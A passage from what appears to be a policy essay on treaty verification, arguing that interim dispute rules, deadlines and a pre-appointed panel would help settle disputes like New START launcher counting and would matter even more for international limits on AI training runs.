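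A treaty could also specify what happens while a dispute remains open. Suppose New START had counted each converted launcher until both sides confirmed the conversion. The Americans would have been 97 over the limit and had a strong reason to satisfy Russia, but Russia could have kept them over the limit by never confirming anything. If a launcher stops counting as soon as its owner declares it converted, the owner has no reason to do more to satisfy the other side, which is roughly what happened.

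Either rule would work better with a deadline. If the two states hadn't agreed within 90 days, for instance, a panel they had appointed in advance could decide temporarily how to count the launcher. Certificates would help the panel by showing which facts both sides accept and which premise is still in dispute. Governments have been unwilling to give outsiders that much power, but they might accept a temporary ruling on 56 launch tubes more readily than a final judgement on whether they had broken a treaty.

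Such interim rules would matter even more for AI. Five years passed between the first 9M729 tests and the first American complaint to Moscow. A host might need only months to train a model, and Daley warns that proof of a forbidden training run comes too late to serve as a warning if the host has already finished and copied the model. The host gains from every week of argument if a disputed run may continue while a commission meets, but if the run has to stop, the monitor can use weak objections to slow its rival down. The states could let either side demand a pause of a few days, limit how often it may do so, and require the panel's approval for a longer pause.
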